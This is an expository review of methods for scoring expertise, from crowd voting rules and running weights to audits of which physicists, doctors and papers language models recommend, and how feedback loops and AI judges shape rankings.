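Many platforms use easier checks that only test whether someone is paying attention. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large project that collected people's preferences between AI responses. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in the project's training phase, and the project removed more than 350 people who failed several quality or performance checks. Attention tests can catch careless clicking, but Jon and Kim would pass them.

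An evaluator who hands the work to a chatbot might also pass an attention check. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes one, designed to be simple, that only 24% of crowdworkers passed. The AI models Gemma3 and o3-mini both passed it.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to overturn a mistaken majority without knowing any correct answers. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

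Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say "yes", because it is a large and famous city in the state. Those who say "no" probably know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many people will get it wrong. Suppose 60% of people say "yes", but 90% would if Philadelphia were the capital. People who know these figures, but not which situation they are in, will predict a "yes" share between 60% and 90%. The actual share of 60% is below the average prediction, so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular.

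Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking them to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with the same votes and confidence ratings but opposite correct answers, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence could get both right.

Across 490 items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on questions about state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge questions. In the general knowledge study, people mostly predicted that answers would be split fairly evenly, so the rule had little chance to overturn a majority.

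The experiment on art prices shows how a majority vote can hide expertise. The average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 artwork above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counted this shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

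The gains are smaller when people predict future events. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) compared the method with majority vote and with statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| Forecasts | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
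|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| The same games, top scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US election races, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| The same races, top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The rule's largest advantage over majority vote is three or four races, in the second election row. It did best among people who scored well on a quiz, and marking a quiz still requires known answers.

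The rule also depends on how the correct minority expects others to vote. Suppose Jon and Kim each predict that 10% of evaluators will side with Ines. If she has met their mistake before and predicts 20%, the average prediction is 13%. Her actual share of the votes is 33%, so her answer wins. But if she has never heard of the manual and predicts 90%, the average is 37% and her answer loses. Three people are too few for vote shares to be informative, so a platform would have to collect many more judgments of each item, each with a prediction. Prelec and colleagues add that people can manipulate the result by submitting a dishonestly low prediction for the answer they favour, and suggest a payment scheme to discourage this.

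An expertise recommender could score people by how often they choose the surprisingly popular answer. Asking people to rank candidates directly would be harder. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) notes that the original rule would need a prediction for every possible order, or 120 for five candidates, and so develops a version that works with partial votes and predictions.

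### A running score that stops telling people apart

Some organisations want a score that they can update after each item and explain to the person it describes. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, sets out such a rule in full. It comes from a working system that sorts items on shop receipts so that statisticians can measure inflation. People judge whether a product name belongs in a category such as milk, and each has a weight r:

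- Everyone starts with r = 1.
- The system adds up the weights behind "valid" and the weights behind "reject", and the heavier side becomes the consensus.
- Everyone who voted with the consensus gains 0.1, up to a maximum of 2.
- Everyone who voted against it loses 0.1, down to a minimum of 0.

When a vote is tied, a person decides, and nobody's weight changes. Once a trained model passes a quality check, it can vote alongside people, as discussed in a later section.

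A person who agrees with the consensus 80% of the time gains 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06 per item on average and reaches the cap after about 17 items. A person who agrees 60% of the time gains 0.02 per item and takes about 50. After that, disagreements lower their weights slightly and further agreement raises them back. If their rates of agreement stay the same, their weights average about 1.97 and 1.80.

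If agreement were the same as accuracy, the formula for the best weights would give 1.39 to a person who is right 80% of the time and 0.41 to a person who is right 60% of the time. The first person should then outweigh three opponents like the second, but under the running rule any two of those opponents will normally win. The score mainly separates people who agree more than half the time from those who agree less.

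Beskorovainyi tested the rule on simulated voters. Each run had 1,500 items and 12 voters: five experts who were right 85% to 97% of the time, five mediocre voters at 58% to 72%, and two "adversarial" voters at 35% to 50%. The table shows how many true labels each method recovered, averaged over 60 runs.

| Votes per item | Majority vote | Running weights | Dawid and Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% |
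| 5 | 87.3% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| 7 | 91.0% | 93.2% | 97.0% |

The median final weight was 2.0 for both experts and mediocre voters. With three votes per item, even the adversarial voters had a median of 1.9, probably because each person's own vote makes up a third of the consensus used to score it. With seven votes, the adversarial median fell to 0.4, which explains the rule's small gain over majority vote. Running the rule over the same items up to 20 times made almost no difference. When Beskorovainyi replaced the adversarial voters with mediocre ones, the gain over majority vote disappeared.

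The labels also affected a model trained on them. With three votes per item, the best classifier scored 0.956 (1 is perfect) when trained on either majority or running-weight labels, and 0.973 when trained on Dawid and Skene labels. With entirely correct labels it scored 0.997. Beskorovainyi concludes that an organisation can justify using the running score when it needs a number it can audit, but not as the most accurate method.

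*STABLEVAL* (2026) found a similar advantage in a simulation of people rating AI systems. With up to 40% adversarial raters, the Dawid and Skene method kept the lowest error while majority vote got much worse. But every method put the systems in almost exactly the right order, so the choice of method matters less to anyone who needs only the order.

Beskorovainyi's simulated voters also make independent errors, as the Dawid and Skene method assumes, but real evaluators may not. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes the method as sensitive to wrong assumptions and majority vote as robust to them. The method's advantage of up to seven points could therefore be smaller on real data.

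In the example of Jon, Kim and Ines, the cap even helps Ines a little. She agrees with the consensus 60% of the time, so her weight averages about 1.8 against 2 for each of the others, whereas the Dawid and Skene method gives Jon and Kim all the influence. They still outvote her in every dispute because they always vote together. If their manual were wrong about six answers in ten instead of four, she would agree with the consensus only 40% of the time, and her weight would fall by 0.02 per item on average. Although she had been right every time, her weight would be close to zero after about 50 items.

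## What language models do when asked to name experts

The methods described so far all score people already in the system's records, such as employees, forum users or paid evaluators. A chatbot asked for the leading experts on volcanoes will name some, but it may have no list of volcanologists to choose from.

### How a model composes a name

A search index stores records about people and returns those that best match a query. It can rank people badly or miss someone, but it can't return a person who has no record. A language model working from memory writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each piece by how likely it is to follow the text so far. If a physicist's name often appeared near "condensed matter" in the training text, the model will probably write that name when a user asks for experts in condensed matter.

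This works less well for people who rarely appear in the training text. Suppose the text mentions a volcanologist called Elena Rossi only twice. After writing "Elena", the model may give another surname a higher probability than "Rossi" and produce a plausible name that belongs to nobody in the field. Daniele Barolo, who led the first audit described below, told Computer Weekly that this is why language models can't be treated as databases.

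*Remembering Unequally* (2025) asked models to list scholars' coauthors. DeepSeek R1 once returned 13 names labeled "hypothetical examples". Another time it responded that it couldn't consult a database and suggested Google Scholar, which is much more useful. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) asked models for 50 scholars in a field and told them that all had to be real. Such an instruction may make a model more careful, but it doesn't provide a source for checking the names.

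Some invented experts appear repeatedly. beSpacific's *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026) summarises research from Samsung and the University of Warsaw on "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen", two nonexistent people who appear in hundreds of AI-generated documents as volcano experts, astronauts and academic coauthors. According to 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing*, Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar (two search engines for research papers) index such names without verifying them. A search index can therefore return an invented person once a model has put that person's name on a paper.

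Many chatbots can also search the web before they answer. When they do, they are more likely to copy names from the pages they retrieve than to make them up, so their lists of experts depend on who is easy to find online.

### How auditors score a list

Three audits called *Whose Name Comes Up?* have tested which scholars language models name. In the first, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open-weight models, which anyone can download, to name physicists. The models were two sizes each of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, plus Gemma 2 and Mixtral. The researchers asked for leading experts in a field, influential physicists, people active in a given period, people at a given career stage, and scholars similar to a named one. They compared the answers with records from the American Physical Society (APS) and OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research.

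Most of the names the models gave belonged to real scientists, but accuracy fell when the request specified a field, a period or a career stage. The models favoured senior and highly cited people, named too many White scholars and too few Asian ones, and reproduced the male majority in physics.

The second audit, by Espín-Noboa and Méndez, measured these problems in 22 models. Its basic accuracy metric is the share of names on a list that match an author in the APS records. This metric can count an invented name as real, such as a made-up "James Smith" who shares his name with someone published in an APS journal. It also counts real physicists who first published after 2020 as errors, because the records end that year.

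Two other measures describe the mix of people on the list. If p is a group's share of the list and q is its share of all the authors in the records, then

diversity = −Σ p log p / log(number of groups)

parity = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|

where Σ adds up the results for all the groups. Diversity is highest when all groups have equal shares. Parity is highest when the list has the same mix as the profession. Suppose 80% of a field's authors are men and 20% are women, and a model names ten people.

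| List | Diversity | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 men, 2 women | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| 5 men, 5 women | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 men | 0 | 0.8 |
| 10 women | 0 | 0.2 |

The all-male list gets a higher parity score than the balanced one, so neither number is a general measure of fairness. Parity is also a poor measure of accuracy. The audit also sorts physicists by citations into the bottom half, the next 30%, the next 15% and the top 5%. A list of only physicists in the top 5% would have a parity of about 0.05, although it could be an excellent answer to a request for the most cited physicists. The models scored between 0.31 and 0.44 on this measure.

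Software guessed the physicists' gender and ethnicity from their names, using American ethnic categories. In earlier tests, the software scored an average of 0.95 for gender and 0.84 for ethnicity, where 1 is perfect. Espín-Noboa and Méndez say the guesses represent how others might perceive a name, not how people identify themselves.

### Real physicists who don't fit the request

Espín-Noboa and Méndez sent each request to the open-weight models twice a day for 31 days, from December 2025 to January 2026. They had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro over ten days in October. The other models included DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 4, Grok 4 Fast and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Depending on the model, 63% to 93% of the names matched a real author. DeepSeek V3.1 was the most accurate. The table gives averages over all the models.

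| Request | Names that match a real author | Names that fit the request |
|---|---|---|
| Condensed matter and materials physics | 90% | 59% |
| Physics education research | 82% | 48% |
| Active in the 1950s | 97% | 77% |
| Active in the 2000s | 89% | 77% |
| Early-career (up to 10 years) | 73% | 15% |
| Senior (at least 20 years) | 90% | 80% |

The early-career row is the most worrying for anyone looking for new talent. A student who looks up the suggested names will usually find real physicists, and could easily conclude that the list is good. The student would have to check when each person started publishing to notice that most are too senior.

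Models also named people when a request had no correct answer. For example, when asked for physicists whose scholarly record resembled that of a politician, such as Emmanuel Macron, they produced a usable list within three tries about half the time.

The lists changed from one request to the next. The audit measured this by dividing the number of names that two successive lists shared by the total number of distinct names across the two. The average was 0.56 for the top five physicists and 0.28 for the top hundred. Two lists of 100 names that score 0.28 share about 44 names.

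### What web search and prompts change

According to the abstract of the 22-model audit, web search mainly improves technical quality while reducing diversity and parity. The detailed results support this only in part. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested web search only on the two Gemini models. About 90% of the names these models gave were already real without search, and searching made little or no difference to that figure. With search, the models usually produced a usable list less often. Gender and ethnic diversity did fall. Parity fell on the top-100 lists but was mostly stable elsewhere.

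Web search is a plausible cause of the drop in diversity. Espín-Noboa and Méndez point out that it favors people who are visible online, who tend to be senior or based in richer countries, and that online visibility is an unreliable guide to a scholar's standing. A search engine for publications might work better, but the audit didn't include one.

Asking for a gender-balanced list of 100 experts increased gender diversity, but fewer of the names were real. Accuracy fell furthest when the prompt asked for only women, only Black scholars or only people with few citations. A general request for a diverse list improved the gender mix but did not reliably improve anything else. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, changed which names appeared but did not bring in a wider range of people.

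In the third audit, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers depend on who seems to be asking. They tested 43 models, and the newest proprietary ones were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. The researchers told each model that it was either a PhD student seeking an advisor or a director seeking to hire, in Ecuador, Germany, Japan, Canada or South Africa. They then asked for one, five or ten professors in one of six disciplines. They wrote every prompt in English, Spanish and German and ran each version ten times, for 928,800 queries in total. They checked the answers against 6.7 million scholars in Semantic Scholar.

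Language and role explained almost none of the variation in any measure. Location explained 31% of the variation in how many countries the scholars came from and 24% in their ethnic mix. Prompts set in Japan produced the least varied lists and the most prominent scholars. One possible reason for the prominence is that databases merge different people whose Japanese or Chinese names look the same in Latin letters, which makes one "person" seem extremely productive.

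The audit also scored whether the scholars worked in the country named in the prompt. Compared with Germany, this score was about 18 points higher for Japan and 30 points lower for Ecuador. But the prompt gave the country only as the asker's location, with no request for local scholars, so a student in Quito may be happy with the name of a professor in Toronto.

The number of names requested, which users can easily control, had a large effect. Asking for five scholars instead of one lowered the share who worked mainly in the right field by about 30 percentage points, and asking for ten lowered it by about 42. Longer lists scored higher on parity, mostly because one person can't have the same mix as a whole profession. Somebody who wants a reliable name is better off asking for very few, or checking the later ones with particular care.

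All three audits can show whether a person exists and roughly fits the description, but not whether that person's judgments are right, so they don't measure expertise as the earlier sections defined it.

### Choosing between doctors

Real people differ in many ways, which makes it hard to tell why a model named one of them. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026) avoided this problem by using invented doctors. Each model saw five profiles of family doctors and recommended one. The researchers randomly set each doctor's patient rating, number of reviews, fee, experience and other details, along with a name that suggested a gender and an ethnicity. If profiles with high fees are recommended less often across thousands of choices, the fee must be the cause.

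Seven models gave 40,068 usable responses. Six were small open-weight models and the seventh was GPT-4o-mini, so all of them are far behind current systems. A model picking at random would select each of the five profiles 20% of the time. The table shows how much each change affected a profile's chance of selection.

| Change in the profile | Effect on the chance of selection |
|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 points |
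| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 points |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 points |
| Fifth on the list instead of first | −6.2 points |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +3.8 points |
| Female instead of male name | +2.5 points |
| University hospital instead of independent practice | +0.3 points (could be chance) |

Gillani and Baig add up the largest effect of every attribute and report that ratings account for 37.7% of the total. This share depends on the attribute values they chose. If the best rating had been 4.3 instead of 4.7, the effect of ratings would have been 8.1 points and their share about 13%, other things being equal. Each attribute's effect can also be converted to dollars. A $100 increase in the fee subtracts 20.0 points and the better rating adds 31.4, so the rating is worth about $157 per visit.

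The models chose doctors with South Asian names 2.9 points more often than doctors with White-sounding names. The gap was 2.8 points for Hispanic names and 1.3 points for Black names, with no clear difference for East Asian names. Researchers have found the reverse with human employers. In an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, identical résumés got 50% more callbacks with names like Emily or Greg than with names like Lakisha or Jamal.

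The comparison is loose, since hiring a stranger differs from choosing a doctor. The audit also failed one of its own checks, because different names meant to suggest the same gender and ethnicity did not do equally well. Part of the apparent preference for a group may therefore be a preference for particular names. Gillani and Baig suspect that fairness training has overcorrected, but they didn't test this.

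An auditor who read only the models' explanations would have wrongly concluded that names played no role. Depending on the model, 57% to 91% of the stated reasons mentioned the rating, but at most 0.03% mentioned gender or ethnicity.

Gillani and Baig also tried four newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, on 50 of the choices. Ratings and fees mattered in much the same way, and all four models chose women more often than men. They chose 31% to 36% of the doctors with East Asian names, 12% to 19% of those with White names and 9% to 13% of those with Black names. Every model saw the same 50 sets of profiles, so if the East Asian names happened to come with better ratings or lower fees, all four would show the same false pattern. The researchers rightly treat this part as exploratory.

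### The same paper with a different reputation

A similar design can test whether models favor prestige. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 250 research questions in computer science, each with ten papers to choose from. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, publication venue and citation count, along with its authors' names, employers and h-indices. An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.

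The researchers then changed the papers' reputation details but kept the titles and abstracts the same. In one version, they swapped these details between high-prestige and low-prestige papers. In another, they gave middling papers elite reputations. The table groups the models' picks by the papers' real standing.

| | Top papers | Middling papers | Low papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
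| Share of the candidates | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Picks with real details | 52.1% | 20.8% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| Picks after the swap | 32.5% | 29.0% | 20.2% | 18.3% |
| Picks with middling papers inflated | 49.1% | 22.8% | 12.0% | 16.1% |

With their real details, top papers won far more often than expected from their numbers. After the swap, they lost nearly all of this advantage, although their abstracts were unchanged. Inflating the middling papers had a much smaller effect, raising their share by two points.

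Jinadu and colleagues give more prominence to the finding that 39.2% of recommendations changed after the swap. This figure overstates the effect of prestige because it includes changes that would have happened if the same prompt had been run twice. In the physician audit, models that answered the same question five times gave their most common answer between 73% and 99% of the time. Random changes wouldn't systematically move picks away from the top papers, so the table is better evidence.

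The newest models did best, changing their recommendations 22.4% of the time for GPT-5.4, 24.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 63.2% for the small Llama 3.1. Companies have since released stronger models, and the trend gives some reason to expect them to rely less on reputation, but that would need testing.

Telling a model to ignore prestige helped only partly. A strongly worded instruction to judge the abstract alone cut the rate of changed recommendations from 44.2% to 31.4%, and cut the share of explanations that mentioned prestige much further, from 31.6% to 7.6%. A milder instruction seems to have backfired on the three newest models, whose rates rose by 2.4 to 4.8 points, though the rise is statistically significant only when the three are combined.

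A pilot with three small models suggested that where a paper was published mattered most and the authors' institutions hardly mattered. Institutions may matter more in peer review. *Prestige over merit* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini review one manuscript under 40 invented author names, four institutions and ten fields, producing 402,500 responses. Jinadu and colleagues cite it as evidence that the institution affects the model's scores.

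These results needn't conflict. A new manuscript hasn't been published or cited yet, so the institution may be the main sign of prestige that a reviewer sees. However, all 402,500 reviews were of one manuscript, so we can learn little from them about how the effect varies from paper to paper. It might be small for a paper with an obvious flaw and large for one that is hard to judge.

### When prestige is fair evidence

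A model may be right to prefer a paper from a famous journal. An abstract doesn't show whether the experiments were sound, and the journal's reviewers have at least read the rest of the paper. Suppose the results of 60% of papers in selective journals hold up, compared with 40% elsewhere. The odds that a result holds up are then 1.5 to 1 in selective journals and 0.67 to 1 elsewhere, which differ by a factor of 2.25. Someone who has only the abstract should take this into account, but the journal's name should make almost no difference to someone who has repeated the experiment, because they have much better evidence.

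Prestige is also easy to count more than once. A famous journal brings a paper more readers and so more citations, which raise its authors' h-indices. A model that treats the journal, the citations and the h-index as three independent reasons to trust someone makes the same mistake as a group that counts three people who read the same blog post as three witnesses.

Whether a model should consider prestige also depends on what the user wants. Citations are clearly relevant when a user asks for the most influential physicists, but less so when they ask who would be a good PhD advisor. Jinadu and colleagues count a change of recommendation as bias because their prompt asked for the paper that best addressed a question, and they accept that it wouldn't be bias if the user had asked for highly cited work. Their clearest evidence comes from the strongly worded instruction to judge only the abstract.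 Any remaining effect of prestige is a failure to follow that instruction, even if prestige is informative.

Swapping experts' reputations shows that prestige affects a model's choice, but not whether the model gives it too much weight. A model that always prefers the more famous of two otherwise identical experts could be right to do so, because if fame is even slight evidence of expertise, the more famous expert is more likely to be the better one.

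A test could tell the two apart by making the model trade prestige against something else, as the physician audit did with fees. Researchers could show a model forecasters' accuracy records and vary the university listed beside each name. If the model is equally likely to choose someone from a famous university who has been right 70% of the time and someone from an unknown one who has been right 80%, it treats the famous name as worth ten percentage points of past accuracy.

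The researchers would next check how forecasters with equal records perform on new questions. If those from famous universities do two points better, the model gives the university's name about five times the weight it deserves, which is prestige bias. If they do ten points better, the weight is about right. None of the audits above takes this second step, because none has later results for the people or papers the models chose.

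### Making oneself more likely to be named

The audits suggest several ways people could improve their chances. A doctor can ask patients for reviews, reply to feedback or lower the fee, all of which made a recommendation more likely. A dishonest doctor could buy 400 fake reviews, and a model that sees only the total couldn't distinguish them from real ones. Scholars can make their work easier to find online, which should help when the chatbot searches the web. It will do little for a model that answers without searching until the developer trains a new version on more recent text.

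Jinadu and colleagues describe two experiments on web pages that provide more direct evidence. Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) added citations, statistics and quotations to pages and made them up to 40% more visible in AI-written answers. Puerto and colleagues (2025) found that techniques designed for chatbots were largely ineffective compared with ordinary search engine optimisation (making a page rank higher in search results). They also found that the gains shrink as more people use the techniques, because one page can rise only if another falls. Gains should shrink in the same way for people trying to be named as experts, since a list of five experts has only five places.

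Neither experiment tested whether a person can get a chatbot to name them as an expert. Faking prestige may not work well on newer models, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose papers with inflated reputations slightly less often than chance. But "Elena Vasquez" became a published volcano expert even though she does not exist and could not have sought the reputation. A real person could cheaply put their name on hundreds of AI-written pages, and a chatbot that searched the web might then find those pages and count each one as further evidence of expertise.

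## How a ranking changes the record it is computed from

People can deliberately change the evidence behind a ranking by publishing fake pages. A ranking can also change its own evidence when everyone is honest, because people act on it and the results of their actions go into the record.

Suppose Nadia and Omar each answer 70% of database questions correctly. Their company's system first sends each of them one question. Nadia gets hers right and Omar gets his wrong. From then on, the system sends every question to the person with the better record.

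If the score is the share of correct answers, Nadia has 100% and Omar has 0%. Her score will drift down towards 70%, but it can never reach 0% because she got her first question right, so Omar will never receive another question. When two people are each 70% accurate, exactly one of them gets the first question right 42% of the time.

A more cautious system wouldn't conclude so much from one answer. It could add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to everybody's record, so that the score is

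(right answers + 1) / (all answers + 2)

Nadia's score is then 67% and Omar's is 33%. Omar gets another question only if Nadia's score falls below his. The quickest way for that to happen is for her to get the next four questions wrong, which has a probability of 0.8%. The probability that her score ever falls below his, including after longer sequences of answers, is about 1.1%.

The company loses more correct answers when the unlucky person is the more accurate one. If Omar were right 90% of the time and Nadia 60%, the same start would occur only 6% of the time. But after that start, Omar would have a 96% chance of never getting another question, and the company would get about 30 fewer correct answers per hundred questions.

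A manager would have trouble noticing the problem, because Nadia's score settles close to her true accuracy and she does as well as it predicts. Omar's score is the one that is wrong, and the system gets no new evidence about him that could correct it. A system like this corrects scores that are too high, because it keeps testing the people who have them, but it doesn't correct scores that are too low.

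### Three causes

Omar's trouble comes from unequal chances to be tested. It would happen even if the company marked every answer perfectly.

A different problem arises if nobody knows the right answers and colleagues rate each reply instead. They see Nadia's high score beside her name and give her the benefit of the doubt. Omar could answer as many questions as Nadia, equally well, and still fall behind, because her high score leads colleagues to rate her more favorably, and those ratings are then used to compute her score.

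Practice can also widen the gap. After 500 questions Nadia may have improved from 70% to 85%, while Omar has had no chance to learn. Any fair test would now confirm the ranking, although it wasn't correct when the system made it. The company has a very good specialist but nobody to replace her when she leaves.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and classifies feedback loops by the part of the process that a decision changes. The three causes fit into this classification as follows.

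| Cause | What the ranking changes | Type of loop |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal chances to be tested | Which results the system gets to learn from | Machine learning model loop |
| Swayed ratings | The recorded signs of a person's skill | Feature loop or outcome loop |
| Practice | The skill itself | Individual loop |

A hiring algorithm is a typical case of the model loop, because it learns how well people work only if the company hires them. Swayed ratings belong to the feature loop when the system uses them as evidence about a person, and to the outcome loop when it treats them as the correct result it is trying to predict. (A later section covers loops that pass through a trained AI model.)

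The classification also includes a sampling loop, in which a decision changes who takes part. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups, one of which was less interested in the item the platform could recommend. Users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. Forum members whom nobody asks for help may leave too, and then nobody can find out that they were underrated.

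Feedback can also correct errors. In another simulation, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest, and accurate new observations gradually removed the error. Nadia's score became more accurate in the same way, falling from a lucky 100% to close to its true value.

### When people see what others chose

It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether a person's high score has swayed later ratings, because the person may simply be good. One solution is to run the same process several times from the same starting point. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with a music website in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, now known as the Music Lab study.

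Across two experiments, 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the song and band names, while others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

Different songs succeeded in different worlds, even though the worlds had the same songs and similar visitors. A song's share of the downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the people who saw no counts. Popular songs also took a larger share of the downloads in all eight worlds than among people who saw no counts. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed songs from most to least downloaded, than in the first, which arranged them at random.

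Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among listeners who couldn't see download counts. When listeners could see the counts, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. If the same holds for experts, a public ranking may separate the best from the worst fairly well, while much of the order in between may depend on luck. The comparison is loose because choosing a song, unlike trusting an expert, can't later be shown to be wrong.

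In a follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd astray*, researchers reversed the true popularity ranking in a similar market with 12,207 participants. The paper reports that for most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not last across the market as a whole.

Visitors to Music Lab chose which songs to play, so a high count could bring a song more listeners and also lead them to judge it more favorably. The study mixes these two effects. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, came closer to separating them. For five months they added a first vote to randomly chosen comments on a news site similar to Reddit. According to iiab.live's *Social influence bias*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, 4,049 comments received an up-vote, 1,942 received a down-vote and the rest of the 101,281 comments served as a comparison.

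An artificial up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up. If 100 such viewers would otherwise have given ten up-votes, they would now give about 13. The advantage grew as more people voted, and final ratings were 25% higher on average. A false down-vote also attracted further down-votes, but other users corrected it with extra up-votes, so it made no clear difference in the long run.

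In his blog post on the study, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) concludes that at least part of the added votes' effect came from people changing their opinions, rather than from a change in who voted. He accepts that the added votes drew attention to the comments and led more people to vote. But the researchers found little sign that the votes attracted a different kind of voter, and the proportion of up-votes changed within groups of the same users.

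The effect also depended on the subject. MIT News reports that up-votes led to more up-votes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". This is weak evidence that a forum about databases would be less affected. The economist Matthew Jackson asked whether the difference depends on how subjective a topic is, but that wouldn't easily explain why "fun" and IT gave the same result.

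Both studies measured opinions of songs and comments, not of people. If the results also hold for people, an undeserved high score at the start should last longer than an undeserved low one, as long as others still see the person's work and can correct the score. Nobody could correct Omar's score, because he had no new answers to vote on.

### When following others makes a group more accurate

Letting people see one another's results can also help. In *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020) put online workers into groups of 12. Each worker saw 20 scatter plots, one per round, and estimated the correlation in each, a number describing how closely the points follow a line. The true correlation in each round was the same for everyone in a group, but some saw clear plots while others saw plots with few points or misleading outliers,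 and nobody knew whose plots were clear.

In each round, people first guessed alone. In the connected groups, they then saw the guesses of up to three others and could revise their own. Afterwards the researchers showed everyone how well each member was doing. Some groups had fixed connections, while in others people could choose whom to follow in the next round.

Groups whose members could choose whom to follow made errors 18% smaller than groups with fixed connections. After members had five rounds to work out whom to follow, the difference was 40%. The average guess of all 12 members of such a group had a 16% smaller error than the best member of a group whose members worked alone, so the benefit didn't come just from everyone copying the top scorer. Almaatouq and colleagues found that people also tended to stick to their first guess when it was accurate and to move towards others' guesses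 when it wasn't.

After ten rounds, the researchers reshuffled who got the clear plots, so the old reputations became misleading. The groups spread their attention a little more widely for a while, then focused on the newly well-informed members.

They could recover because everyone, including people nobody followed, kept answering every question. After someone received clear plots, their record soon improved. In the earlier example, if the company gave Nadia and Omar another 100 questions each, their expected scores would be 69.9% and 68.9%, so the unlucky start would hardly matter.

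The scores were also based on the correct answers, so being popular couldn't raise anyone's score, whereas the number shown in Music Lab was a measure of popularity. In a second experiment by Almaatouq and colleagues, all the connected groups could choose whom to follow, but they received different information about performance. The correlation between a member's performance and number of followers was 0.62 when people saw everyone's results, 0.3 when they saw only their own and 0.2 when they saw none. In simulations, adding noise to the scores gradually removed the advantage of following others, until the groups did no better than separate individuals.

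An expertise recommender should bring similar benefits where outcomes are known quickly and the system can test everyone, as with daily sales forecasts. A recommender on a platform that can check evaluators only against one another is more like Music Lab.

### How people work when an AI will judge them

People may also change their work to suit the system that scores them. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to caption 20 photographs each. They told about half that a human would judge the captions and the rest that ChatGPT would. Both groups had the same three criteria (interesting, effortful and accurate) and could earn $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. In fact, both ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and three graduate students graded all the captions.

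| | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's average grade (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Graduate students' average grade (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected an AI judge wrote longer captions in less time, and ChatGPT gave those captions lower grades. But the graduate students gave them slightly higher grades. For these graders, the paper's conclusion that quality fell depends on an adjustment for length. The students awarded about one extra point per 100 characters, so 22 more characters should have added about 0.22 points. Grades rose by only 0.10, so the longer captions were worse than their length would predict.

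Whether that counts as lower quality depends on what the captions are for. If longer captions are more useful because they contain more detail, the AI-judged group did slightly better by the students' grades. A reader who has to read thousands of them would prefer the shorter ones.

The researchers' main sign that people had used an outside tool, such as a chatbot, was pasted text. Pasting doesn't explain the lower quality, because the students gave pasted captions higher grades. Almog and colleagues suggest that human approval is a reward in itself. When asked how happy a high score from their evaluator made them, people with a human judge averaged 4.41 out of 5, and those with ChatGPT averaged 4.09.

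The experiment took place in November 2024, and people may now have different ideas about what an AI judge favors. It also compared an AI judge with a human one, so it can't show how people would have written with no judge. Still, the results suggest a risk for recommenders that estimate expertise from documents. If employees write more because an AI is judging them, such a system could count the extra text as extra knowledge.

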